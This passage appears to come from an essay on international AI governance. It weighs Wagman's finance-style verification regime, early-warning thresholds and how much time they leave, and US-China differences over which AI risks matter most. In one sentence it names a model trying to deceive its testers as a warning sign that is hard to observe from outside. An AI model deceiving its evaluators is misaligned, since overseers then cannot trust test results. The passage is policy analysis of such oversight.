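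In *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing*, Wagman (2026) accepts that perfect verification is impossible. She wants cheating to be detectable and the penalties large enough to make complying the better choice. Her model is finance. Independent panels would judge whether companies and states meet agreed criteria. Those that comply would gain trust and market access, and those that don't would face rising costs. She considers an understanding between Washington and Beijing essential but wants a broader coalition, such as the G20, to support it.

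Other sources support parts of the idea. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* proposes early-warning thresholds set below the red lines that no system should cross. Tan Kiat How, a Singaporean minister, said in September 2026 that countries should agree on when additional safeguards take effect, according to The Straits Times' *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting* (2026).

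Setting the brake early is sound, but it can still leave little time to act. Suppose a warning indicator doubles every four months and the parties set the brake at half the dangerous level, which gives them four months to act. If evaluators report every three months and the governments then argue for six weeks, the time could run out before anyone slows down. A brake at a quarter of the dangerous level allows eight months but also stops much more harmless work, and either government could call it a false alarm.

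Most of Wagman's signs are also hard to see from outside. Satellites and customs records can show that a country is adding computing power, but only someone inside the laboratory can tell how much of its research AI does or whether a model has tried to deceive its testers. Wagman notes that evaluators inside companies don't solve the problem between rival states. Nine of the twelve leading developers have set thresholds at which a model requires extra caution, but even they share no benchmark, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026).

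The comparison with finance is useful for drawing private companies into an agreement, since banks carry out much of the work against money laundering, but it is less convincing on punishment. The Task Force suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but has not put it on its blacklist, which suggests how hard it is to isolate a large economy. Investigators can also freeze stolen money years later, whereas copying a model can't be undone. Market access might still be a reward for China, which asked in Geneva for relief from American chip controls, but the United States would have to give up part of its lead to offer it.

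The two governments might find it difficult to agree on the list. Wagman assumes that both fear losing control of AI. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, published an essay on the dangers of AI that put deepfakes, influence operations and other threats to social stability first and cyberattacks second. Thorbecke reports in *AI armageddon looks different from China* that the essay did not mention human extinction. She thinks Beijing is unlikely to accept a pause that Washington dictates. Cyber capability appears on both lists, so the two governments could start by agreeing on a test for it and adopt the brake after comparing results.
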